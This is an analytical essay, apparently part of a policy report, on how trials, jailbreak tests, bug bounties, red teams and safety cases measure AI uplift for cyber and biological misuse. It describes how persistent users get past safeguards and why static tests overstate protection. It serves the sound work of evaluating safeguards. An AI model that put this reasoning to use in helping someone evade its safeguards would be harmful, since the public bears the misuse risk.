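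Another contest included both human-only teams and teams using AI agents under human supervision. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, about 73% of the 120 AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the 958 human-only teams. The AI teams' advantage in the share of challenges solved was largest among lower-ranked teams, which fits RAND's finding about novices.

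However, teams chose whether to enter with AI, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the teams that chose it and those that didn't. The percentages also leave out teams that registered but never attempted a challenge. Counting every registered team, as an intention-to-treat analysis would, gives rates of about 56% and 33%.

The practice systems in RAND's tests did not react to an attack. Sperisen and colleagues argue that such tests now need active defenders who can detect and counter an attacker, particularly since AI may help defenders too. They expect this to make the tests much more complicated and expensive, and the results would depend on how good the defenders were.

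### Whether attackers would use it

Before the RAND trial began, Lukošiūtė and Swanda argued in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) that tests of what AI can do measure risk poorly unless researchers also ask whether attackers would adopt it. One of their examples is phishing, in which criminals send fraudulent messages to steal passwords or money. AI can write such messages well, but the FBI's complaint centre found no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. Difficulty writing the messages had probably not been holding criminals back.

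Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested three chatbots on 100 technical requests of the kind an attacker might make. The chatbots complied with at least 90% of the requests but gave correct answers to only 33% to 55%. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk to be moderate because this kind of help sped up known methods, required existing technical knowledge and did not allow complete novices to carry out a whole attack.

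RAND's trial broadly supports that judgement for the chatbots of 2025, but its follow-up shows that the judgement quickly went out of date. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had noted that agents then took great skill to set up, and said that more attackers might adopt them if that changed. They also discussed the objection that researchers should test widely to get early warning, because nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous. The speed of the change makes that objection stronger than it looked in early 2025.

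Evidence from criminals themselves points the other way. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) examined how people in underground forums talk about AI. The researchers searched a collection of more than 100 million posts for discussions from November 2022 onwards, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*. Until the end of 2025, AI mostly helped already skilled people with routine programming. Low-skilled people found AI coding tools of little use compared with ready-made scripts. From 2026 many more people in the forums used AI to write code, but still only the skilled did so effectively.

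The conflict with the trial may come partly from a difference in what AI is compared with. RAND compared novices who had AI with novices who did not. A low-skilled criminal can often use someone else's script, so AI helps him only if it does better than the script. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had asked researchers to compare AI with the tools attackers already have. The novices' gain of 18 points might be close to zero for a criminal with a good script.

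The forum study is weaker evidence about agents because it appeared in March 2026 and could cover only the first weeks of the year. People who use AI successfully for crime also have reasons not to discuss it, even on an underground forum, so the posts may overrepresent those who tried it and were disappointed.

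## When a trial result is a lower bound on an attacker's gain

Some people argue that a trial finding little uplift must understate the danger, because real attackers would try harder than paid volunteers. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* makes a similar argument about tests of AI models on their own. It describes their scores as typically lower bounds on the model's true ability, because a motivated user with time and resources can probably get more out of a model than a standard test does, for example by giving it better tools or training it further on specialist data.

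Anything that improves the model's work raises its score. Uplift, however, compares people who have AI with people who don't, and extra effort can help both groups. The model's score in a trial can therefore be a lower bound on what a determined attacker would get from it, but the measured uplift may not be.

### Conditions for a lower bound

As before, $q(1,e)$ and $q(0,e)$ are the chances of success with and without AI at effort $e$. Here $e$ is the participants' typical effort, and $e^*$ is a determined attacker's greater effort. To isolate the effect of effort, we assume for now that the attacker has the same abilities, equipment and obstacles as the participants.

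| Trial result | It is a lower bound for the attacker if |
|---|---|
| Somebody succeeded with AI | No further condition |
| Success rate with AI | Extra effort does not lower the chance of success |
| Difference between the arms | Effort adds at least as many percentage points with AI as without it |
| Ratio between the arms | Effort multiplies the chance with AI by at least as much as the chance without it |

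One success is enough to show that a task is possible with AI. Sperisen and colleagues showed this without a control arm by running an agent on the hacking challenges. A trial in which nobody succeeds gives a lower bound of zero, which is uninformative. A success also doesn't show how much AI contributed. In the biology trial, four people completed the core sequence with AI, and five completed it without.

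The success rate with AI is in most cases a lower bound for a determined attacker, since trying harder usually helps. But on the long virology exercise in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, assisted participants' scores fell slightly as they spent more time on it. Chance also affects the measured rate, so a cautious analyst would use the bottom of its uncertainty interval. For the biology trial's core sequence, that is about 2%, compared with the observed 5%.

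The condition for the difference is

$$q(1,e^*) - q(1,e) \;\geq\; q(0,e^*) - q(0,e)$$

For the ratio, the condition is

$$\frac{q(1,e^*)}{q(1,e)} \;\geq\; \frac{q(0,e^*)}{q(0,e)}$$

If AI helps at all, and effort does no harm without it, the condition for the trial's ratio to be a lower bound is stricter than the condition for its difference. Suppose greater effort raises success from the trial's 5% to 20% without AI, and from the trial's 10% to 36% with it. The difference grows from 5 percentage points to 16, so the trial understated it. But the ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.8, because effort multiplied success by 4 without AI and by only 3.6 with it, so the trial overstated the ratio.

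### Adding the same effort to both arms

The log-odds of success are the natural logarithm of the odds. A 10% chance of success has odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.11. Statisticians often add effects on the log-odds scale because the total always converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

The table starts from a trial in which 5% succeed without AI and 10% succeed with it. It assumes that extra effort adds the same amount to the log-odds of success in both arms. Adding 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, adding 3 by 20, and adding 6 by about 400. The row with −2 represents people who are less able or less committed than the participants.

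| Added to the log-odds | Without AI | With AI | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.7% | 1.5% | 0.8 | 2.10 |
| 0 (the trial) | 5.0% | 10.0% | 5.0 | 2.00 |
| +1 | 12.5% | 23.2% | 10.7 | 1.85 |
| +3 | 51.4% | 69.1% | 17.7 | 1.34 |
| +6 | 95.5% | 97.8% | 2.3 | 1.02 |

As the unaided chance of success rises, the difference grows to a peak of about 18.5 points, when 41% succeed without AI and 59% with it. It then shrinks, returning to 5 points when the rates are 90% and 95%. In this example, the trial's 5 points is a lower bound on the gain of any more determined attacker whose unaided chance is below 90%. Above 90%, the attacker hardly needs AI, and the trial overstates his gain.

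The ratio falls the whole way. For anyone who tries harder than the participants did, the trial's ratio of 2.0 is an upper bound.

This could mislead a developer who has promised to add protections when the ratio reaches 2. A trial with half-hearted participants would require the protections and a trial with very determined ones would not, even though AI added 18 successes per hundred attempts in the determined group and only five in the half-hearted group.

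### Effort that helps one arm more

The table assumes that effort helps equally with and without AI. If it doesn't, the trial result can be higher or lower than the attacker's gain, as the next table shows for the same trial.

| Extra effort | Without AI | With AI | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth the same in both arms (+3 and +3) | 51% | 69% | 18 | 1.3 |
| Worth more with AI (+1 without, +3 with) | 13% | 69% | 57 | 5.5 |
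| Worth more without AI (+3 without, +2.4 with) | 51% | 55% | 4 | 1.1 |

Extra effort helps people with AI more than people without it when those without it get stuck on something that no amount of trying will solve, like the weakest American pupils in the paid maths test. If an assistant had supplied the knowledge those pupils lacked, trying harder could have helped them. Zhang and colleagues' written questions seem to fit this pattern, since extra time helped mostly the group with AI.

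Effort helps more without AI than with it when a determined person could have learned the same things elsewhere. For example, Aguirre and colleagues measured how much a chatbot helped novice hackers get started. A persistent attacker could have found that help elsewhere, so they might gain less from a chatbot than the novices did.

Uplift can be negative even for a determined attacker. An attacker who knows when to ignore the AI can avoid this, but a beginner who cannot recognise a wrong answer may work very hard on it.

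### Which way each feature of a trial pushes

Attackers also differ from participants in ability, equipment and obstacles. The table gives the direction in which each difference probably skews the trial's figures. "Too low" means the trial probably understates the figure for a determined misuser. These are judgements, and nobody has measured most of them.

| Feature of the trial | Success rate with AI | Difference between the arms |
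|---|---|---|
| Weak incentives | Too low | Either |
| Short training in using AI | Too low | Too low |
| Older models | Too low | Too low |
| Laboratory and materials supplied | Too high | Either |
| Tasks set separately | Too high | Either |
| Safeguards switched off | Too high | Too high |
| No human helpers for the control arm | No effect | Too high |
| No need for secrecy | Too high | Either |
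| Participants abler than many attackers | Too high | Either |

More of the trial's features make the success rate too high than make it too low, but that doesn't show that the rate is too high overall, because one large effect can outweigh several small ones. Having a laboratory, for example, probably raises the success rate far more than a bonus does.

Training in using AI mostly affects the people who have it, so the direction of its effect is clearer than for most other factors. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift in someone who had never used such a system, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it. Another complained that people confuse how well participants use AI now, which a trial measures, with how well they will use it after a few years of practice, which a developer wants to know when deciding whether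 to release a model.

The entry for safeguards applies only to misusers of commercial models. Somebody who downloads an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can copy) can remove its refusals and train it further on biology. Open models usually lag behind the best commercial ones, so a trial of commercial models without their filters may be a rough guide to what open models will offer somewhat later.

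Access to human helpers matters to the comparison because AI may replace them. Nobody in the biology trial could ask another person for help, but participants with AI could still ask it questions. If control participants could have asked a knowledgeable person, they might have closed part of the gap. Participants with AI would have gained from this too, though probably less.

A trial that supplies equipment can inflate participants' success, but it can also hide uplift because it leaves out any help the AI gives with acquisition. Anthropic's trials covered acquisition. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists their uplift ratios as 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) These ratios are for planning, not practical work.

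The age of the models has a less obvious effect through the control arm. As AI becomes part of ordinary tools, researchers may come to treat last year's systems as the normal baseline, which one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called the "boiling frog" problem. If each of five generations multiplied success by 1.3 relative to the one before, no single trial would look alarming, but together they would have multiplied success by 3.7.

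### Why "no significant difference" is not an upper limit

Researchers report no significant difference when their results would not be surprising if AI had no effect. A small trial can easily produce this result even when the effect is large. Sperisen and colleagues describe the earlier hacking trial as having found statistically insignificant uplift, yet the estimated uplift for novices on its easiest chain was 18 percentage points.

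Several biology studies have reported null results of this kind. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists a 2024 exercise with 15 teams that found no significant uplift, an OpenAI trial with 50 experts and 50 students that found at most a mild, non-significant uplift, and an Anthropic laboratory study with eight people that found no evidence of uplift. It also lists the large result from Zhang and colleagues, 4.16. The studies used different tasks, models and measures, so it is not surprising that their results vary, and the null results do not disprove the large one.

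A trial with no successes can show how little a null result may exclude. If $n$ people have AI and none of them succeeds, the highest success rate still compatible with that, at the usual 95% standard, is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If none of four participants succeeds, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is 53%. If none of 100 succeeds, the limit is about 3%, but 20 independent people who each had a 3% chance would still have about a 45% chance of at least one success.

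The top of an effect's confidence interval limits how large the effect is likely to be. To use that limit, researchers have to decide how much uplift would be too much, preferably before they see the data. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report what results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. It applies mainly to tests of models on their own, but the same practice suits trials. If the largest tolerable ratio were 3, an interval that ended at 2.6 would be reassuring, but if it were 2, the same interval would not rule out too much uplift.

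Even a very large trial would only put a bound on the uplift for the route it tested. An attack may have many routes, and researchers have to pick one or a few to run a study. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others.

### What the limit of 2.62 excludes

Hong and colleagues report 2.62 as the upper limit for both the observed ratio on the core sequence and their statistical model's estimate for a typical task. The match is a coincidence. They base their conclusion about the size of the effect on the model, which they say excludes average effects above about 2.6.

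This finding is useful because people had been debating the risk with very little data from real laboratories, and some feared that AI would make novices many times more likely to succeed. If the model is right, average effects that large are very unlikely for people like the participants, working for eight weeks on similar tasks with the AI systems of mid-2025.

The limit applies to an average, and a small group within the trial could have gained much more. Suppose each arm has 100 people, 10 of them determined, and everyone has a 10% chance of success without AI. If AI raises the determined people's chance to 50% and leaves the other 90 people's chance unchanged, expected successes rise from 10 to 14, a ratio of 1.4, while the ratio among the determined people is 5.

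Hong and colleagues tested whether AI's effect on the cell-growing task depended on participants' reasoning ability, biology experience or previous use of AI, and found no convincing sign that it did. The strongest sign was for previous use of AI, but chance alone would produce a pattern at least that strong about 12% of the time. Detecting a difference in effect between two halves of a trial's participants takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size, so these tests could easily have missed a real difference. They also couldn't test whether AI helped more determined participants more, because they had no measure of determination.

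The ratio also depends on how hard the tasks were. About 78% of the control arm passed the pipetting task, so AI could not have raised success there by more than a ratio of 1.28, however good it was. Suppose that AI multiplied the odds of success by 3 on every task:

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 91% | 1.2 |
| 55% | 79% | 1.4 |
| 6.6% | 17% | 2.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 3.0 |

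The same help produces a larger ratio on a harder task. A real attack is probably much harder than the tasks in the trial, so a limit on the ratio for a typical task does not directly apply to the attack.

AI's effect on the chance of success can also compound over several steps. By the model's estimate, AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42. If an attack needed three such tasks and success at each was independent, AI would multiply the chance of completing all three by 2.9. In the trial, though, people who managed one task tended to manage others, and AI did not help with every task. The model's estimate for the core sequence is 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35), lower than its estimate for a single typical task. Results could differ for steps the trial left out.

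Hong and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They caution that their results may not be appropriate as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", or of what AI could do with better interfaces or connections to tools that automate laboratory work. They do not claim that 2.62 is the most that AI could do for a determined attacker.

### The wrong people or the wrong motives

Critics of the biology trial argue that a small uplift for novices does not show that the risk is small. They say, in part, that hourly pay does not attract people as driven as someone who wants to kill on a large scale, and that a four-hour lesson leaves many participants unaware of what the models can do. Their main evidence is that many participants never uploaded images.

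The argument about motive is weaker than it looks when applied to uplift. More motivated novices would probably have succeeded more often in both arms, and the log-odds example shows that the ratio between the arms could then have been smaller. The argument about skill with AI is stronger because that skill helps only people who have AI, though heavier users in the trial did not clearly do better.

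Critics also object that novices are the wrong people to study. Members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons, had graduate degrees in chemistry and biology, and a senior American biodefence researcher probably carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001. People with some training know what to ask and can spot a bad answer, so they may benefit from a better model well before novices do. If so, a developer that waits for uplift in novices will recognize the risk late.

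Others think that trial participants are already more capable than most terrorists. Half of those in the biology trial had a background in biological sciences, though they were new to laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* expects student participants to be motivated and familiar with AI, which many people who want to cause mass harm may not be. Global Security Review's *Is Bioterrorism Really on the Horizon?* discusses a security exercise in which, by its account, a professor and two graduate students got past safety rules and recreated the 1918 influenza virus. It questions whether this tells us much about terrorists, who start with less knowledge and have easier ways to be violent.

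This objection is sound for success rates, because a success by trained scientists does not show that an untrained person could do the same, and so is not a lower bound for him. The implication for uplift is less clear. In the log-odds table, less able people have a much lower chance of success with AI than the participants, but a slightly higher ratio of that chance to their chance without AI. The table assumes that AI multiplies everyone's odds equally, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. Aguirre and colleagues found signs that AI helped weaker hackers more. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that in the contest between human-only and AI-assisted teams, experienced teams became much more productive and less skilled ones did worse. But Help Net Security's account of the same contest says lower-ranked teams had the larger advantage.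 The two accounts seem to use different measures, and neither settles whether AI helps less skilled people more.

One reason to care about novices, even if experts benefit first, is that there are many more of them. Suppose that one person in a million would carry out a mass attack if they could. We would then expect 300 such people in a population of 300 million, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with doctorates in biology. If each willing novice had a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, the expected number of successes would be 0.03, and each willing expert would need a 15% chance to match it. This assumes that biologists are no more likely than anyone else to want to attack, and that an expert's attack would do no more harm than a novice's. The anthrax case is a reason to doubt at least the second assumption, since knowledge and access to dangerous material tend to go together.

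People with a first degree in biology or chemistry who use AI well fall between these groups. They are more numerous than the experts and more capable than the novices, and AI may change their prospects the most in the next few years. The biology trial admitted only novices, so it provides no estimate for them.

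## Tests of safeguards by attackers who adapt

How much any of these people could gain also depends on whether the AI system will answer them, and a determined misuser will try to get past its safeguards. A trial could therefore measure three kinds of uplift that are easy to confuse. In an invented example, 5% of people can do a dangerous task with only the internet.

| What people have | Success rate | Uplift |
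|---|---|---|
| A model without safeguards | 20% | 15 points |
| A safeguarded model, used in the ordinary way | 7% | 2 points |
| A safeguarded model, used by people who keep working against the safeguards | 16% | 11 points |

The safeguards removed four of the 15 points against persistent users, but a developer who looked only at ordinary use would conclude that they had removed 13.

The biology trial came closest to measuring uplift without safeguards, because the AI arm used models with their safety classifiers switched off. RAND's hacking trial measured ordinary use, since participants met refusals and dealt with them as best they could. The trial of written biology questions by Zhang and colleagues also mostly measured ordinary use. Getting past the safeguards was not the task in any of the three trials, so they don't show what persistent users would gain.

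### Testing with a fixed list

The simplest way to test a safeguard is to send a model a list of harmful requests and count how many it answers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes such a test of the company's safety classifiers. Anthropic generated 10,000 prompts that imitated *jailbreaks*, meaning attempts to trick a model into giving answers it should refuse. Of these prompts, 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the classifiers, and 4.4% succeeded with them.

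A static test like this tends to overstate protection against a determined person. The developer has to choose the safeguards first, and the misuser can then look for whatever works best against them. Write $s(a,d)$ for the chance that attempt $a$ succeeds against safeguards $d$. The test measures the average over a fixed list of $n$ attempts, while a well-informed misuser gets the maximum over all possible attempts:

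$$\max_a s(a,d) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(a_i,d)$$

If 44 prompts in a list of 1,000 always worked and the other 956 never did, the measured success rate would be 4.4%, but anyone who knew one of the 44 would succeed every time.

The test also leaves out learning from failure. A person can work out what triggered a refusal and change the next attempt, but the test program sends each prompt once, regardless of earlier results.

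The list of attacks also stays the same. It contains only the kinds of attack that its writers knew about, and a developer who adjusts a safeguard until it blocks the whole list may end up with one that blocks little else.

Static tests are still useful because they are cheap and repeatable, and they let a developer compare two versions of a safeguard under the same conditions. They can also understate protection, because they leave out account bans and because a single answer may be of little use on its own. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which commissioned the hacking trial, accepts static tests, automated attacks and red-team exercises as types of evidence in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. It recommends that outsiders gather or check some of the evidence, and that developers repeat their assessments as new jailbreaks appear.

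### Fraud scripts

AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* describes a more realistic kind of scripted test, which simulates a conversation of several steps between a criminal and a chatbot. The tests cover romance scams, impersonating a company's chief executive and identity theft. For each crime, AISI wrote versions for a non-technical person, a technically skilled person and an organised group. It ran more than 20,000 tests on 14 models and scored the responses with marking guides it developed with law-enforcement experts.

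Of the responses, 88.5% scored low on whether a criminal could act on them directly, and 67.5% scored low on whether they brought information together better than a basic web search. Only 5% to 7% looked ready to use or showed specialised insight, and nearly all of those came from open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. AISI concluded that current text models give limited practical help with fraud.

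That conclusion describes an average over models, but a criminal can choose which model to use. If one model in 14 always gave ready-to-use help and the other 13 never did, 7% of responses would be ready to use, yet a criminal who had heard about that model would get help every time. The real results were less clear-cut. Still, AISI found that safeguards mattered more than a model's size or age, which suggests that a fraudster would benefit from choosing the least protected model, and AISI notes that such models are widely available.

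The tests had no human participants and no control arm, and the simulated criminals had no money at stake. AISI acknowledges that determined people can still exploit weaker safeguards.

### Paying people to break in

In a *bounty programme*, a company pays outsiders for finding weaknesses in its products. AI companies mostly offer bounties for *universal jailbreaks*, single techniques that work on many harmful questions.

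Anthropic invited independent testers to attack a prototype of its classifiers, offering up to $15,000 for a single technique that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, by Anthropic's estimate, and nobody succeeded. However, the prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical, and a safeguard that refuses more is harder to get past.

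In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody answered all eight in the first five days. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

Later programmes kept the same basic design. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased system protecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*) and later raised the reward to $35,000 (*Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) set out similar challenges. In July, OpenAI (2026) made its programme permanent and doubled the reward.

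| Programme | Participants | Task | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, prototype | Invited testers | Ten questions, one technique | $15,000 |
| Anthropic, public demonstration | Anyone | Eight questions, with a smaller prize for using several techniques | $20,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Accepted applicants | Ten questions, with a smaller prize for using several prompts | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Vetted applicants | Five questions, one prompt | $25,000 |
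| Anthropic, continuing since 2026 | Accepted applicants | A set of biology questions, one technique | $35,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 onwards | Accepted applicants | A fixed biology challenge, one technique | $50,000 |

These programmes imitate a determined misuser much more closely than a trial does. Participants choose how long to work, can change approach after every failure, and earn more only if they succeed. The company also needs only one participant to find a hole in the safeguards, just as a group of attackers would need only one member to find one.

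The result depends heavily on what counts as success. In the public demonstration, one person found a universal jailbreak, but four people got detailed answers to every question. A misuser wants answers to his own questions, whether or not a single technique produces them all. Companies have good reason to focus on universal jailbreaks, because one person can share such a technique with thousands of others. But people may have obtained dangerous answers even if nobody has found a universal jailbreak.

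OpenAI's rules for the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 programmes also required participants to get their answers without triggering the company's moderation system, a condition that resembles a real misuser's need for secrecy.

Most of these programmes also bind participants to secrecy, so outsiders depend on the companies to publish results. Anthropic has published detailed results for its first two programmes. When OpenAI doubled its reward, it did not say whether anyone had won the previous reward.

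### What a bounty leaves out

If Anthropic had ended the demonstration two days earlier, nobody would have passed all eight levels, and the company could have reported that 339 people had tried and failed. A misuser who spends months on a plan has no such deadline.

Failing to find a jailbreak is weak evidence that a safeguard is secure. If testers found universal jailbreaks at a steady rate, finding none in 3,000 hours would be compatible, at the usual 95% standard, with a rate of one per 1,000 hours. A thousand hours is about six months of full-time work for one person, or 20 hours each for a group of 50. Zhang reports that David Krueger, a machine learning professor, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

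The rewards may also be too small to keep people trying. In the demonstration, Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day. Divided by the total hours participants spent, that is about $8 an hour. Anthropic later paid out $55,000, or about $15 an hour, but participants could not have known that it would. The average participant spent 11 hours. Some people attack AI systems for the challenge or the reputation and would do it unpaid, but anyone who was there mainly for the money had good reason to stop early.

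Other features made the demonstration easier than real misuse. An automated grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a misuser would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left its classifiers unchanged all week, but on a live product it could have investigated suspicious accounts and updated its defences.

### Expert red teams

AISI's specialists have red-teamed models from several developers, with more success than the bounty hunters. AISI says they have found universal jailbreaks in every system they have tested. In joint exercises with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse, AISI found dozens of weaknesses.

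AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that the later one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. Computer Weekly reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours. This is a large improvement, but several hours is not long for someone who has planned an attack for months. These figures are for experts, and a novice's time would differ. AISI also notes that protection varies between models and that the increase applies only to certain types of harmful request.

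Hours of human work may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Developers can make the same result look better or worse by choosing what to divide it by. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports one high-risk vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours of red-teaming. The paper states this as 0.005 per thousand queries, the lowest rate of any method Anthropic has tested. It is also one vulnerability in roughly the hours a full-time employee works in a year. Hours are the better measure for estimating how long a misuser would need, because a person can make more than a hundred attempts an hour.

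Getting past a safeguard may also leave the user with a worse assistant. Anthropic found that some jailbreaks reduced Claude's score on a set of PhD-level science questions from 74% to as low as 32%. The loss varied between jailbreaks, and the company expects that attackers could find ones that preserve more of the model's ability. Persistent users who succeed in getting answers may therefore still gain less than they would from the same model without safeguards.

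### From red-team hours to a misuser's delay

A developer needs more than a figure such as "several hours" to judge whether a model is safe to release. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use such a figure in making that judgment. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example is for a hypothetical developer whose model would be dangerous without safeguards.

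The developer proceeds as follows:

1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what a misuser would need to ask.
2. Red-teamers try to get the safeguarded model to fulfil them, while the developer records how many requests each person has fulfilled after each hour of work. An answer scores between 0 for useless and 1 for as helpful as the answer from the model without safeguards.
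3. A separate team measures how long it takes to replace a banned account. The main red team keeps its accounts, but the developer adds this time to its record whenever a ban would have occurred.
4. The developer combines the results into an estimate of $E(r)$, the time that a misuser would need to spend on evading safeguards in order to fulfil $r$ requests.

The estimate then enters a model of risk. Let $a$ be the expected number of attempts per year, $D$ the expected damage from a successful one, and $p(t)$ the chance of success for someone who spends time $t$. Let $f(t)$ describe how much time misusers are willing to spend. The expected damage per year is

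$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

The developer calculates this once with $p(t)$ for people who have no AI model and again for people who have the safeguarded one. The difference is the uplift, measured in damage.

Safeguards enter the model purely as a delay. If a misuser makes $Q$ requests a day, $r$ requests take $r/Q$ days without safeguards and $r/Q + E(r)$ days with them, and he reaches the same chance of success at the end:

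$$p_{\text{with safeguards}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{without safeguards}}\big(r/Q\big)$$

In an invented example, a plan takes 90 requests at three a day, or 30 days. Red-teamers need 120 hours to get the answers and would have lost two accounts, each taking 20 hours to replace. The total of 160 hours adds 20 eight-hour days, so the plan now takes 50 days. Ten people a year try it, anyone who finishes has a 10% chance of success, and nobody who stops early succeeds.

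| | Days needed | Share willing to spend that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 90 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Model without safeguards | 30 | 40% | 0.40 |
| Model with safeguards | 50 | 15% | 0.15 |

The safeguards cut the uplift from 0.35 to 0.10 successes a year, a reduction of about 70%. The whole reduction comes from people who would spend 30 days but not 50. The 15% who would spend 50 days or more still get the model's full help, but 20 days later. If all ten people were willing to spend 60 days, the safeguards would not prevent any successes.

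A safeguard that delays misuse protects against determined people only if the delay is longer than they are prepared to wait. Red teams measure the delay but not misusers' patience, which Clymer and colleagues estimate from surveys of experts on the threat. They describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is more useful than no model.

### Why a lazy red team is worse than a lazy participant

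Low effort can push the result of an uplift trial in either direction, but in a test of safeguards it makes the safeguards look stronger than they are, because a bored red-teamer takes longer to find a way through or never finds one. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the developer to hire people with proven skill, pay them a wage plus a large bonus for success, and drop those who perform much worse than the others. Red-teamers should hold no shares in the developer, since a shareholder would profit if the model passed.

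They also want the red team to have at least the resources of the misusers in question, including a cash budget, information about the safeguards and access to black markets where people sell jailbreaks. A misuser need not discover a jailbreak himself, so the time a red team spends on a weakness nobody else knows about is a poor guide to how long he would take to copy a published jailbreak.

Several other choices make the estimate deliberately cautious. Red-teamers can start with the easiest requests, whereas a misuser would need answers in the order his plan requires. Red-teamers also learn how well each answer scored. If these choices let the red team evade the safeguards faster than a misuser would, the developer will underestimate the delay and overestimate the risk. Clymer and colleagues warn that too much caution burdens developers with false alarms.

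The safety case covers only novices who work alone with less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks on the attempt. The developer has to argue separately that the AI system gives no dangerous help to anyone else, including groups with trained scientists such as Aum Shinrikyo. The calculation also assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, although a more helpful AI system might lead more people to try. Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false, but that a developer can make up for this by choosing pessimistic values.

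### Patching in time

A misuser of a live product faces a developer who also adapts, unlike the participants in a one-week demonstration. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that updates its safeguards every 24 hours to block the jailbreaks it has found. In their red-team test, the developer updates the safeguards after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first, because a red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could otherwise fulfil every request on the list within a day. A misuser would take longer, since they would have to stop and do the work that each answer called for.

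Even daily updates may fail, so Clymer and colleagues also simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. In their example, the risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level because an attack takes a long time to prepare, so a developer who promises to fix the problem or restrict access within one month would act in time. Both periods depend on the numbers they chose, and the argument fails for any harm that someone could cause within a few days or with a handful of requests.

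In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way past the model's safeguards and used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it withdrew the model from everyone. It then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access on 1 July.

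The episode took less than a month, during which withdrawing the model protected the public. The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests. By August, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company had loosened its separate biology safeguards, which then diverted about 85% fewer requests to a weaker model. A red-team result from June would therefore not describe the biology safeguards that a misuser met in the autumn.

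Anthropic says the Amazon technique gave users little new ability, because weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. It has since proposed rating a jailbreak by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The first criterion adds a comparison that red-teaming usually lacks, which matters because a jailbreak can defeat a safeguard completely and still provide almost no uplift.

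### Models that anyone can download

This delay does not apply to open-weight models, because users can remove their safeguards. A persistent user then gets close to the uplift they would get without safeguards. Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones range from four months to a year.

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version for worst-case misuse to test how dangerous other people could make it. Wallace and colleagues describe the work in a study. Zhang reports that this version scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Other leading open-weight models did about as well, and the best open and closed models were within five points of the estimated score of human experts. According to Zhang, the study concluded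 that releasing the model could add new biological risk.

For a model that cannot be recalled after release, this kind of test is better suited to studying determined misusers than a red-team exercise, because it assumes the safeguards will fail and measures what the model can do without them. The team that trained the model probably had more skill and computing power than most misusers, which makes the result a cautious estimate. But a misuser can wait for better training methods and tools, so the worst case measured in 2025 may be exceeded a year later. The test also scored a model answering questions by itself. In the biology trials, good answers helped novices much more on paper than at the bench, so a gap of 1.2 points between two models is weak evidence of how much either would help a person in a laboratory.

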